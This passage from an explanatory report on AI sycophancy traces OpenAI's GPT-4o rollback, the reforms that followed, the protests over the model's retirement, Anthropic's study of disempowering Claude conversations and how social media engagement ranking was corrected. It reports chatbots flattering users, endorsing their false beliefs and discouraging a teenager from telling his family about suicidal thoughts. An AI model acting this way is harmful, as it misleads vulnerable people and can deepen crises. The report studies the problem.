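| Milder sycophancy in the default model | 27 March 2025 | Release of GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 133 days |
| The same model on offer to any ChatGPT user | 27 March 2025 | Retirement of GPT-4o, 13 February 2026 | 323 days |

The last figure is so long partly because users protested when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August, and the company restored it for paying customers.

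### Harm before the update

The longer lags matter more because people were having troubling conversations with ChatGPT before the April update. In March, Altman and other leaders received a burst of puzzling emails from users who said that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked senior colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this alerted the company to the behaviour. These users were delighted, so their emails would not have been counted as complaints.

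In the same month, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a woman filed a complaint about OpenAI with the US Federal Trade Commission after her son had a "delusional breakdown". Also in March, Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. He died in April, and his parents later sued. His first conversations about suicide came weeks before the update, so it cannot have caused them.

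Similar cases followed the rollback. In May, after weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, a New York accountant became convinced that he was living in a simulation. Some of those weeks may have overlapped with the April update, but the restored version was in use by then. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died.

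These cases don't establish that sycophancy caused the crises. Among hundreds of millions of users, many will become ill whatever a chatbot tells them. Even after releasing GPT-5, a less flattering model, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users in a sample of conversations, which would be about 560,000 people. The Human Line Project, a support group, reports that most of the 300 cases of delusion it has collected involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model for over a year, and would probably lead such a list even if it were no worse than its rivals. The argument for a causal link rests more on how the models behave in tests. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the group Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

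OpenAI also had earlier evidence that heavy use might be a bad sign. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, so the study can't show that use caused the harm. But a company that treated a rise in daily visits purely as success would count these heavy users among its best results.

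In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Nobody at the company was yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Public complaints led OpenAI to fix the flattery shown in screenshots, but gave it little information about people who talked to the chatbot alone for hours and believed what it told them.

### What became of the promised reforms

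OpenAI kept its most concrete promise, to measure sycophancy before releasing a model. It published the results for GPT-5 and also trained against sycophancy, using a sycophancy score as a reward signal. This addresses the cause more directly than a rollback does, but training on the score risks overstating the improvement, as in the courtroom experiment of Wei and colleagues. OpenAI does not explain whether a separate judge scored the final test. The drop in sycophancy in real conversations is more reassuring than the drop on the test, but it also depends on how OpenAI identifies sycophancy. The AI commentator Zvi, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, thought GPT-5's sycophancy had improved but "still isn't great".

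OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, also introduced new tests, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI wrote that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced the answers that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. Georgetown Law objected that the company had not described in detail how it identified problematic exchanges. Outsiders therefore cannot verify much of the reported improvement.

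OpenAI's promise to block launches over personality and other behaviour problems, even when A/B results look good, is harder to check, because a launch stopped internally usually leaves no public trace. In June 2025 OpenAI did withdraw an update to o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it. Its automated monitoring had detected more content flags, and the company did not wait for a public outcry. But those flags are meant to catch problematic content, and a flattering answer may not trigger one. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase before launch. Its release notes up to August 2026 mention no such phase, although they might not include invitations to volunteers.

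OpenAI has only partly kept its promise to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It listed limitations for a new voice feature in June 2025, but when it changed the tone of its default models in February, March and May 2026, it described only the improvements. On 10 January 2026 it shortened the time that a reasoning model spent on each answer, because users preferred faster responses. It first disclosed this in its notes on 4 February, when it also admitted that it had accidentally shortened another setting. User approval had again led to a product change that users would have struggled to trace, because a slightly worse answer is hard to recognise.

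A small change in March 2026 gives the optimists more support. OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as offers to reveal three more things, 13 days after the notes announced that model. It did so even though participants in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues had not penalised an app for similar hints. OpenAI did not explain in the notes what prompted the change, whether earlier models used such phrasing, or whether users' approval had produced it.

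OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and this reform came under the most commercial pressure. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who described the message to the Times. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Two months later, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in another internal memo, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

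OpenAI also continued to use approval data in GPT-5. It trains the component that chooses which model answers a question partly on how often users prefer the responses, alongside measured correctness. None of this establishes that later models became more flattering, because a company can use such data and still penalise sycophancy, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. But the company's business interest in keeping users creates pressure to weaken that penalty, and its own staff decide how strong the penalty is.

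## Whether users and buyers moved away from agreeable AI

In August 2025, ChatGPT users protested because OpenAI had taken away a more agreeable model, a little over three months after complaints about flattery led the company to roll back its April update. On 7 August it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users got no warning and lost the old models as soon as their accounts received the new one. The next day, Altman told users on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August every paying customer could select it again.

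In April, OpenAI fully rolled back its GPT-4o update five days after first releasing it. In August, it took five days to give GPT-4o back to everyone who paid. OpenAI responded to backlash about as quickly when users wanted the more agreeable model back as when they objected to it. Free users, who are the great majority, stayed on GPT-5.

OpenAI also made GPT-5 itself warmer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the model began to say things like "good question" and "great start" more often, and OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports that other users disliked the change. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced an even warmer default model because, it said, users wanted AI that was "enjoyable to talk to".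 Zvi titled his review *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, where "glazes" is slang for flattering heavily.

A model can be warmer without agreeing more, and OpenAI may have achieved this with GPT-5. But the *Nature* experiments on warmth found that warm models also made more mistakes, so a test for flattery alone would not show whether the friendlier GPT-5 was as reliable as the version it replaced.

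### What the protesters valued

Some people had formed a bond with GPT-4o in a few weeks. The Star's *The day ChatGPT went cold* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times story, describes Markus Schmidt, a composer in Paris who first used ChatGPT in July 2025. By the time the model changed, he had gone from asking it to identify flowers to telling it about traumas from his youth. OpenAI had seen a hint of such attachment a year earlier, when outside testers of a more humanlike voice feature told the chatbot "I'll miss you" at the end of testing, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. After the August protest, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that the company had begun to discuss these attachments in public and to treat them as a safety risk.

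Others had practical reasons. A Reddit user whom Willison quotes said that not everybody needs a coding model, and that the change had harmed work that relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, emotional nuance and role-play. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a person who used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. These users had learned the model's habits and built their work around them, so their complaint would have been fair even if GPT-4o had never flattered anyone.

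Lai and a second researcher read 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, posted in the nine days after 6 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. Anger at the lack of choice was a separate theme. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% used the language of rights and consent, compared with 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among posts that used words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these. Users showed the reactance that Jedlička expects, but they directed it at the company for removing the agreeable model.

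*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is a larger study that follows the protest to the end of March 2026, using 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each of those posts could count under two headings.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
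| The style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social and ethical values | 25.2% |
| Help with particular tasks and a shared history | 11.4% |

Among protest posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked for continued access to GPT-4o. About 13% objected to how others portrayed the model's users, for instance as addicted or deluded.

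Attachment was the most common reason in Wu's study, and in Lai's it was more common than dependence for work, but both samples include only people who chose to use a protest hashtag. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu, an independent researcher, used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts. So far, Wu has checked how it sorted the reasons in 200 posts, with one human coder and moderate agreement. Neither study can show what the millions of silent users thought.

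Wu's categories also don't separate agreement from warmth, good listening or good writing. A person who praises the model's empathy might mean that it asked better questions, or that it always took her side. She may not be able to tell which, since participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial felt better understood by the agreeable chatbot. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. That is possible, but it would be unfair to dismiss every protester for this reason, since people also object to losing a good tool. The same model provided useful writing help, comfort and sycophantic advice, so OpenAI could only withdraw all three together.

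### GPT-4o's final withdrawal

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time it gave 15 days' notice and did not reverse the decision, although Wu found that posts under the hashtag peaked around the withdrawal. Business, enterprise and education customers kept the model inside their own custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The protest had kept the model available to paying customers for 190 days after its first removal.

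OpenAI gave two reasons for retiring GPT-4o. Feedback about the model had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) repeats that figure and describes the model's style as people-pleasing.

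The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o. OpenAI does not explain what it is a percentage of. If it counted all users, most of them were on the free plan and could not choose GPT-4o. If, for example, 5% of users could choose it, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice, and every 100 million daily users would include 100,000 who deliberately selected an old model. Since September 2025, ChatGPT had also been able to switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model regardless of the user's choice, which made GPT-4o less attractive to the people most attached to it.

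Even 2% is a small minority, though. Most customers who could have kept the more agreeable model moved to its successors or accepted the default. This gives the optimists some support, because OpenAI did eventually replace a flawed model despite loud opposition. But their case is weaker because the replacement was delayed and OpenAI won acceptance partly by making the successors warmer.

Few protesters talked about switching. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu classified were mainly about alternatives. Lai suggests that attached users saw their companion as inseparable from the model. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Such a user can't take the companion to a rival service, so she complains when another customer might leave.

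### What ChatGPT's growth can show

Users did not leave ChatGPT en masse after the flattery scandal or the reports of users who had lost touch with reality. About 500 million people used it each week in April 2025, and Willison reports 700 million in August. Palazzolo and Drew, in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*, report a later high of 910 million, and OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion in September 2026.

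But a total can rise while many people leave. ChatGPT would have 700 million users in August if 20 million of the original 500 million had stopped using it and 220 million others had joined. The total would be the same if 120 million, almost a quarter of the original users, had left and 320 million had joined. OpenAI knows how many of its customers cancel and when, but it publishes totals.

The weekly user count also doesn't show when people trust the product less but continue to use it. A woman who stops asking ChatGPT about her marriage but keeps using it to convert recipes still counts as a weekly user. Market correction would require her to leave or at least stop paying, and she has no reason to do either while it converts recipes correctly.

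Growth is equally poor evidence that people wanted flattery. The number of weekly users rose by roughly 50 million a month between April and August 2025, while GPT-4o was the default, and by a little under 40 million a month over the following 13 months. Palazzolo and Drew report that growth after GPT-5 disappointed OpenAI's leaders, who had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The slowdown need not mean that the franker GPT-5 put people off, because growth tends to slow as a product runs out of people who have never tried it, and a strong rival had appeared. Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on major benchmarks and drew users away, according to Built In, a technology trade site.

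### An episode in which customers did leave

At the end of February 2026, many Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones because OpenAI had signed an agreement with the US Department of Defense. Tech Digest's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge 295% after OpenAI defense deal* gives figures from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. US uninstalls rose 295% in one day on Saturday 28 February, compared with a usual daily change of 9% over the previous month. ChatGPT's downloads fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. Anthropic had refused to work with the department because of concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and downloads of its chatbot Claude rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. *ChatGPT uninstalls skyrocket 295% after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* (Gülen, 2026) reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT rose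 775% in a day.

It is hard to tell from these percentages how many customers OpenAI lost. Ekpotu (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, writes of millions, but a 295% rise means only that uninstalls nearly quadrupled from the previous day. If, for example, 50,000 Americans had removed the app the day before, about 197,500 did so on the Saturday. The extra 147,500 would be 0.06% of the 250.5 million people who still used the mobile app each day, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*. The figures also cover a single weekend, and some of those people may have come back.

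Still, the episode shows that ChatGPT's users can act quickly and together. They had advantages that a flattered user lacks. The contract was a single public event on a known date, the same for everyone, and newspapers named the company responsible. Users could object to it without judging the quality of an answer, and they had an alternative because a rival had just taken the opposite position. A flattered user sees only his own conversations, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that the leading chatbots were, on average, about as agreeable as the imitation of ChatGPT that they tested. Someone who left ChatGPT over flattery could easily have ended up with a chatbot that flattered him as much.

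### How people rate conversations that mislead them

Even if people rarely leave over agreeable advice, they might rate it badly. Until 2026, the evidence on this came mostly from experiments and public datasets. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which the machine-learning conference ICML accepted in 2026, looked at real use of Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which gave them access to conversations that outsiders can't see.

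Sharma and colleagues looked for three ways a conversation can disempower someone. It can distort her picture of reality, for instance by agreeing that her neighbours are spying on her. It can replace her moral judgement with the chatbot's, as when she asks whether her partner is a bad person and accepts its answer. It can also lead her to act against her own values, as when she sends her sister an angry message the chatbot wrote. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They counted a distortion as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

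The researchers took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers read machine-written summaries of groups of conversations. The larger model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

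Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Distorted beliefs came mostly from the chatbot endorsing what users already believed, and seldom from the chatbot inventing claims. Users usually asked for the endorsement and then built on it.

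To find out how users rated such conversations, the team graded at least 500,000 more conversations, from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, in which people had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

| Kind of distortion | Thumbs-up rate where it might happen | Thumbs-up rate where there were signs that it had |
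|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Borrowed moral judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions against the user's own values | Above average | Well below average |

The last column partly supports the optimists. People who recognised that they had sent the wrong message rated the conversation lower, so a company that trained on ratings would get some correction from its users. But the first row shows what the slow-failure claim predicts. Users who had adopted a false belief gave good ratings, and most kept believing it.

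The low ratings are also scarce. In the December sample, 0.018% of conversations, about 270, showed signs that users had acted against their own values. The researchers summarised 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential to lead to such actions, nearly 50 times as many. Many of these did no harm, but others may have led to regret after the user had closed the conversation and no longer had occasion to change the rating.

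A high rating for a risky conversation doesn't prove that people like being misled. Someone in distress may be grateful for real help, and someone who asks for a finished message is pleased to get one. The researchers also didn't know how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. They checked whether the pattern arose because some topics attract higher ratings, and found it in every topic.

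The researchers also tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 invented prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers, they generated 32 answers and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more answers did not make the chosen ones much more or much less disempowering. The reward model therefore had little of the bias that appeared in users' clicks, but it would not have removed the problem either.

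In the rated conversations, disempowering patterns became more common during the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, weeks after the ChatGPT rollback had made sycophancy a news story. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the rise took months. People may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or users may have submitted fewer ratings to complain about basic errors as the models improved. The rise suggests that public embarrassment at one company didn't quickly end the behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't show whether OpenAI's repairs worked, because Claude is a rival product.

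Few others can check such findings. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges that outsiders must choose between AI companies' analyses, which often answer the companies' own questions, and public datasets, which lean towards casual use. In a trial, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run studies on Claude data. If other companies did the same, researchers could compare chatbots on the same measure, and buyers could use the results.

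### Rankings based on votes

For now, buyers who want an independent comparison often turn to a public leaderboard. The best known is LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for one. The site turns the votes into scores. In the rating system borrowed from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

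P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their scores. Equal scores give each an even chance, and a 35-point lead gives A about 55%.

Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, and a large number of votes averages out individual whims. When voters can check the answers, as with a request for a working formula, the winner is probably the better one. But people vote right after reading, which is when the tenant liked the flattering reply.

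Flattery can win many votes on some questions and still hardly affect a model's overall leaderboard score. In the votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, the more validating answer led by 23.4 percentage points when the user held a mistaken moral or interpersonal view, which is a win rate of about 62% without ties. If such questions make up a tenth of the votes and two models are otherwise equal, the more agreeable one wins 51.2% of all votes and leads by about 8 points on the leaderboard. A company could gain far more by improving its model's answers to ordinary questions, so the leaderboard gives developers only a weak reason to flatter. Buyers also learn almost nothing from the overall score about which model will tell them that they are wrong.

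Developers can also tune a model to win users' votes. In April 2025 Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high LMArena rank that belonged to an experimental version optimised for conversation. The version customers could download ranked far lower. LMArena then changed its rules, and it publishes scores that adjust for the length and formatting of answers. Adjusting for unjustified agreement would be much harder, because someone would have to know in each case whether the user was right.

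### Whether candour sells

There is little sign that AI companies compete to be frank. The closest ChatGPT comes is an optional style. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists "Candid" among the styles in GPT-5.1, along with "Friendly", "Professional" and "Quirky". OpenAI advertised the default version as warm. The same report says users had "openly rebelled" when the chatbot's personality changed, which helps explain why a company might offer bluntness only to users who choose it.

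A style setting lets people who want criticism get it without changing the default for everyone. But those who select "Candid" already suspect that they need it, and the others keep the friendlier version. Users may also expect too much from the label, because a drier tone did not make agreement any less persuasive in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. OpenAI could publish how many people choose each style and how long they keep it. That would be better evidence of the demand for candour than anything now public, though it would still only show which tone people prefer.

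Some customers openly like AI's praise. Caddy (2026), in *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, found people who enjoyed flattery, the habit she disliked most in AI. They have noticed the flattery and decided to keep it, so a seller of frank chatbots would not win them over by pointing it out.

Businesses ought to be more demanding buyers than individual users. A software firm whose chatbot approves faulty code finds out when the program fails, and a firm that spends heavily on AI can run its own tests before it signs a contract. In one prominent case reported by Built In, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, publicly left ChatGPT for Gemini 3. Built In attributes the switch to Gemini's stronger performance. Better performance can include candour, because a model that accepts a programmer's mistaken assumption writes worse code. Businesses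 that choose a model for its performance may therefore be paying for some honesty without explicitly asking for it.

That pressure is strongest where results are easy to check, and it weakens when the buyer isn't the person getting the advice. A shop with a chatbot on its website wants satisfied customers, so it will probably judge the chatbot by their ratings. An employer that offers staff a chatbot for personal problems may look at how many use it. In both cases a paying business passes the approval signal on to the developer. A business that wanted candid advice would have to test for it, for instance with Ibrahim and colleagues' paired questions, and refuse to buy chatbots that failed.

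## How long correction took for social media

People have used chatbots in large numbers for only about four years, which is too short a time to see how a slow correction ends. Social media companies have tuned their products to users' reactions for much longer. Journalists have published the companies' internal findings, governments have passed laws, and juries have reached verdicts. The dates of these events give a rough measure of how long correction takes.

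### How engagement ranking works

Social media users follow more accounts than they can keep up with, so software decides which posts they see first. The company wants users to come back and look at advertisements, but that goal is too broad to determine which post should go at the top of the screen. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan explains that companies solve this problem by using engagement, which he defines as any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions, such as likes, comments or time spent watching. The software predicts how a user will react to each post and sorts the posts by that prediction, a method that researchers call engagement ranking.

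In January 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by "Meaningful Social Interactions", a weighted sum of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. The company said it wanted more conversation between friends and family. In simplified form, with P for a predicted probability and w for a weight, the score was

score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reshare) + w₃ · P(long comment)

The Wall Street Journal later reported weights of 1 for a like, 5 for a simple reshare and 30 for a substantial comment. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of resharing it and a 0.5% chance of writing a substantial comment. The photo scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.30. A furious political post with chances of 4%, 2% and 2% for the same responses scores 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.74. The political post ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. A substantial comment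 counts in the post's favour even if the user writes it to object.

Companies have fixed their own rankings when a measure they used went visibly wrong. YouTube favoured videos that people clicked on until 2012, when it switched to predicted watch time because ranking by clicks had encouraged misleading and sexualised thumbnails. Instagram reversed some changes after an outcry over its move towards an algorithmically chosen feed.

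Facebook was slower to correct its emoji weights. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that, from 2017, Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that drew angry faces were unusually likely to contain misinformation and abuse. After smaller cuts, the company reduced the angry face's weight to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less of that material and were just as active as before. In all these cases, the company changed how it measured engagement but kept engagement as the goal.

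### What users said they wanted

A feed that people use a lot may still show them things they would rather not see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured this gap on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and used their browsers to collect the first ten tweets the engagement ranking had chosen for each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

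The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the recent ones, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other political side. Participants felt worse about the other side after reading them, and did not prefer the political tweets the ranking had picked for them. Randomised experiments at Twitter had already shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that relied on those experiments would have concluded that users were getting what they wanted.

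Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ones participants said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the reader's own opinions. Ranking posts by what people say they want, instead of what they click, may therefore reduce outrage but show people more opinions they already hold.

The audit covered one platform for about two weeks and recruited its participants from a site for paid online tasks. People may also give survey answers that make them look more thoughtful than they are. But the comparison held fixed the accounts each participant had chosen to follow, so the extra anger came from the ranking.

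### From the ranking change to the settlements

| Date | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Facebook adopts its new ranking | None |
| March 2020 | An internal Instagram presentation reports that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, the app made them feel worse | None |
| September 2021 | The Wall Street Journal publishes this and other internal findings | US states begin an investigation that year |
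| August 2023 | The EU's Digital Services Act starts to apply to the largest platforms | They must assess and reduce risks, and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user |
| October 2023 | A large group of US states sues Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram | None yet |
| February–May 2024 | The European Commission opens cases on addictive design against TikTok and Meta | None yet |
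| August 2024 | TikTok's promise to withdraw a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos becomes binding in the EU | One feature disappears |
| December 2025 | Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media takes effect | Platforms must keep younger children off |
| February 2026 | The Commission provisionally finds that TikTok's addictive design breaks EU law | None until a final decision |
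| March 2026 | Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles find against Meta, and the Los Angeles jury also against YouTube | Damages and penalties, which the companies contest |
| August 2026 | A New Mexico judge limits teenagers' use of Meta's apps, and Meta settles with 47 states | The settlement binds Meta, which says it will appeal the judge's order |

The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had joined YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. It found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict and that both companies appealed in July. A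 second Los Angeles trial ended in settlements soon after jury selection began. Jones (2026), in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, reports that the next trials are set for March, with thousands of lawsuits pending.

American courts have found it hard to order changes to how platforms rank posts. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment right to free speech may protect a company's choice of what to show. In New Mexico, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards the harm it had caused, on top of the $375 million a jury had already imposed. *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* (Moon, 2026) reports that he also capped teenagers' use at 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. But he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment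 as reasons he couldn't order changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

California has tried to regulate feed ranking through a law that limits personalised feeds for minors. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), Meta asked a federal court to block those limits.

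The August settlement went a little further than the New Mexico order because Meta agreed to it. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers worry the same terms would have been found unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. They can also choose a feed without personalisation, which parents can make the default, according to the privacy group EPIC. Infinite scroll stays, with a prompt after every 15 minutes. The Center for Digital Democracy objects in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that the terms do not change Meta's business of selling attention to advertisers, which brings in nearly all its money.

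The settlement costs Meta up to $17.1 billion over ten years, or about $1.7 billion a year, which is modest for a company with 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). About $5 billion of the total depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar duties and payments. If they do, the daily limit falls to one hour. With these conditions, Meta protected itself against the problem that Akerlof and Shiller describe, in which a company that stops exploiting a weakness loses business to competitors that continue.

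How long correction took depends on the starting date. The internal Instagram presentation dates from March 2020 and was published in September 2021.

| Binding response | Months since the internal finding | Months since publication | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to offer a feed without profiling, August 2023 | 41 | 23 | Ranking, for users who choose the other feed |
| Withdrawal of TikTok's reward scheme, August 2024 | 53 | 35 | One feature |
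| Australia's minimum age, December 2025 | 69 | 51 | Who may use the service |
| Meta's settlement with US states, August 2026 | 77 | 59 | Mostly when and how long teenagers may use it, plus an optional feed |

The first binding response came 23 months after publication, or 41 months after the internal finding. The 23 months understates how long the law took, because the Commission had proposed it in December 2020, not in response to the leak. The Journal also described a 2019 Instagram slide with a similar finding, and counting from that slide would lengthen the middle column by a few months to a year or more.

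None of these responses made a platform stop using engagement ranking as the default for adults. If that ranking causes the harm, the correction lag has not ended, and by November 2026 it had lasted eight years and ten months since Facebook's 2018 change. A child who was nine when Facebook made that change was 17 when Meta settled.

### Why users stayed

Dissatisfied users could have left during those years. O'Grady and Scott Morton recount that when Meta ended its third-party fact-checking in January 2025, Zuckerberg admitted there would be more "bad stuff" on its platforms and dismissed people who might leave as "virtue signalling". He evidently did not expect many to leave.

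Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, offer one explanation. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. Then they asked about a break in which other students would deactivate too. Participants had reason to answer honestly because their answers could affect what happened to them.

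| Platform | Payment users needed to leave alone | Amount users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $59 | $28 |
| Instagram | $47 | $10 |

The right-hand column implies that the average TikTok user would have been better off if nobody used it, although the left-hand column, taken alone, suggests that it gave each student $59 of value a month. Users stayed because leaving alone meant missing what their friends saw and talked about. Students who didn't use the platforms would also pay to have others leave, which suggests that some of the harm falls on people who have already left. The findings come from students, whose friends are unusually likely to be on the same apps, and a four-week break may feel different from a world without the product.

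Habit also keeps people on these services. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) used a phone app to follow about 2,000 American adults for 12 weeks. Some could set themselves daily time limits, with no financial incentive to do so. They cut their use of social media and similar apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People in full control of their use would not have needed such limits. Others were paid to use the apps less for three weeks. They were still using them less several weeks after the payments stopped, which indicates that use is partly habit. From these results and a model of behaviour, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

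For someone who spends two and a half hours a day on these apps, 31% is about 46 minutes she would rather have spent differently. The company counts those minutes as a success in its engagement figures. The experiment also supports the settlement's daily time limit, since even limits that adults could choose and change had an effect.

In both experiments, people knew something was wrong and could name the product, but they couldn't act on it without help. Platforms therefore lost few customers over faults that many customers recognised.

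### How measurement got weaker

While users stayed on the platforms, outside researchers lost some of their means of studying the platforms' effects on them. Milli and colleagues collected their comparison tweets through a Twitter data service. The same month, Twitter announced that it would end free access to the service, and the paid versions that followed cost more than most academics could afford. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta described its replacement, the Meta Content Library, as more comprehensive, but it was open to fewer people.

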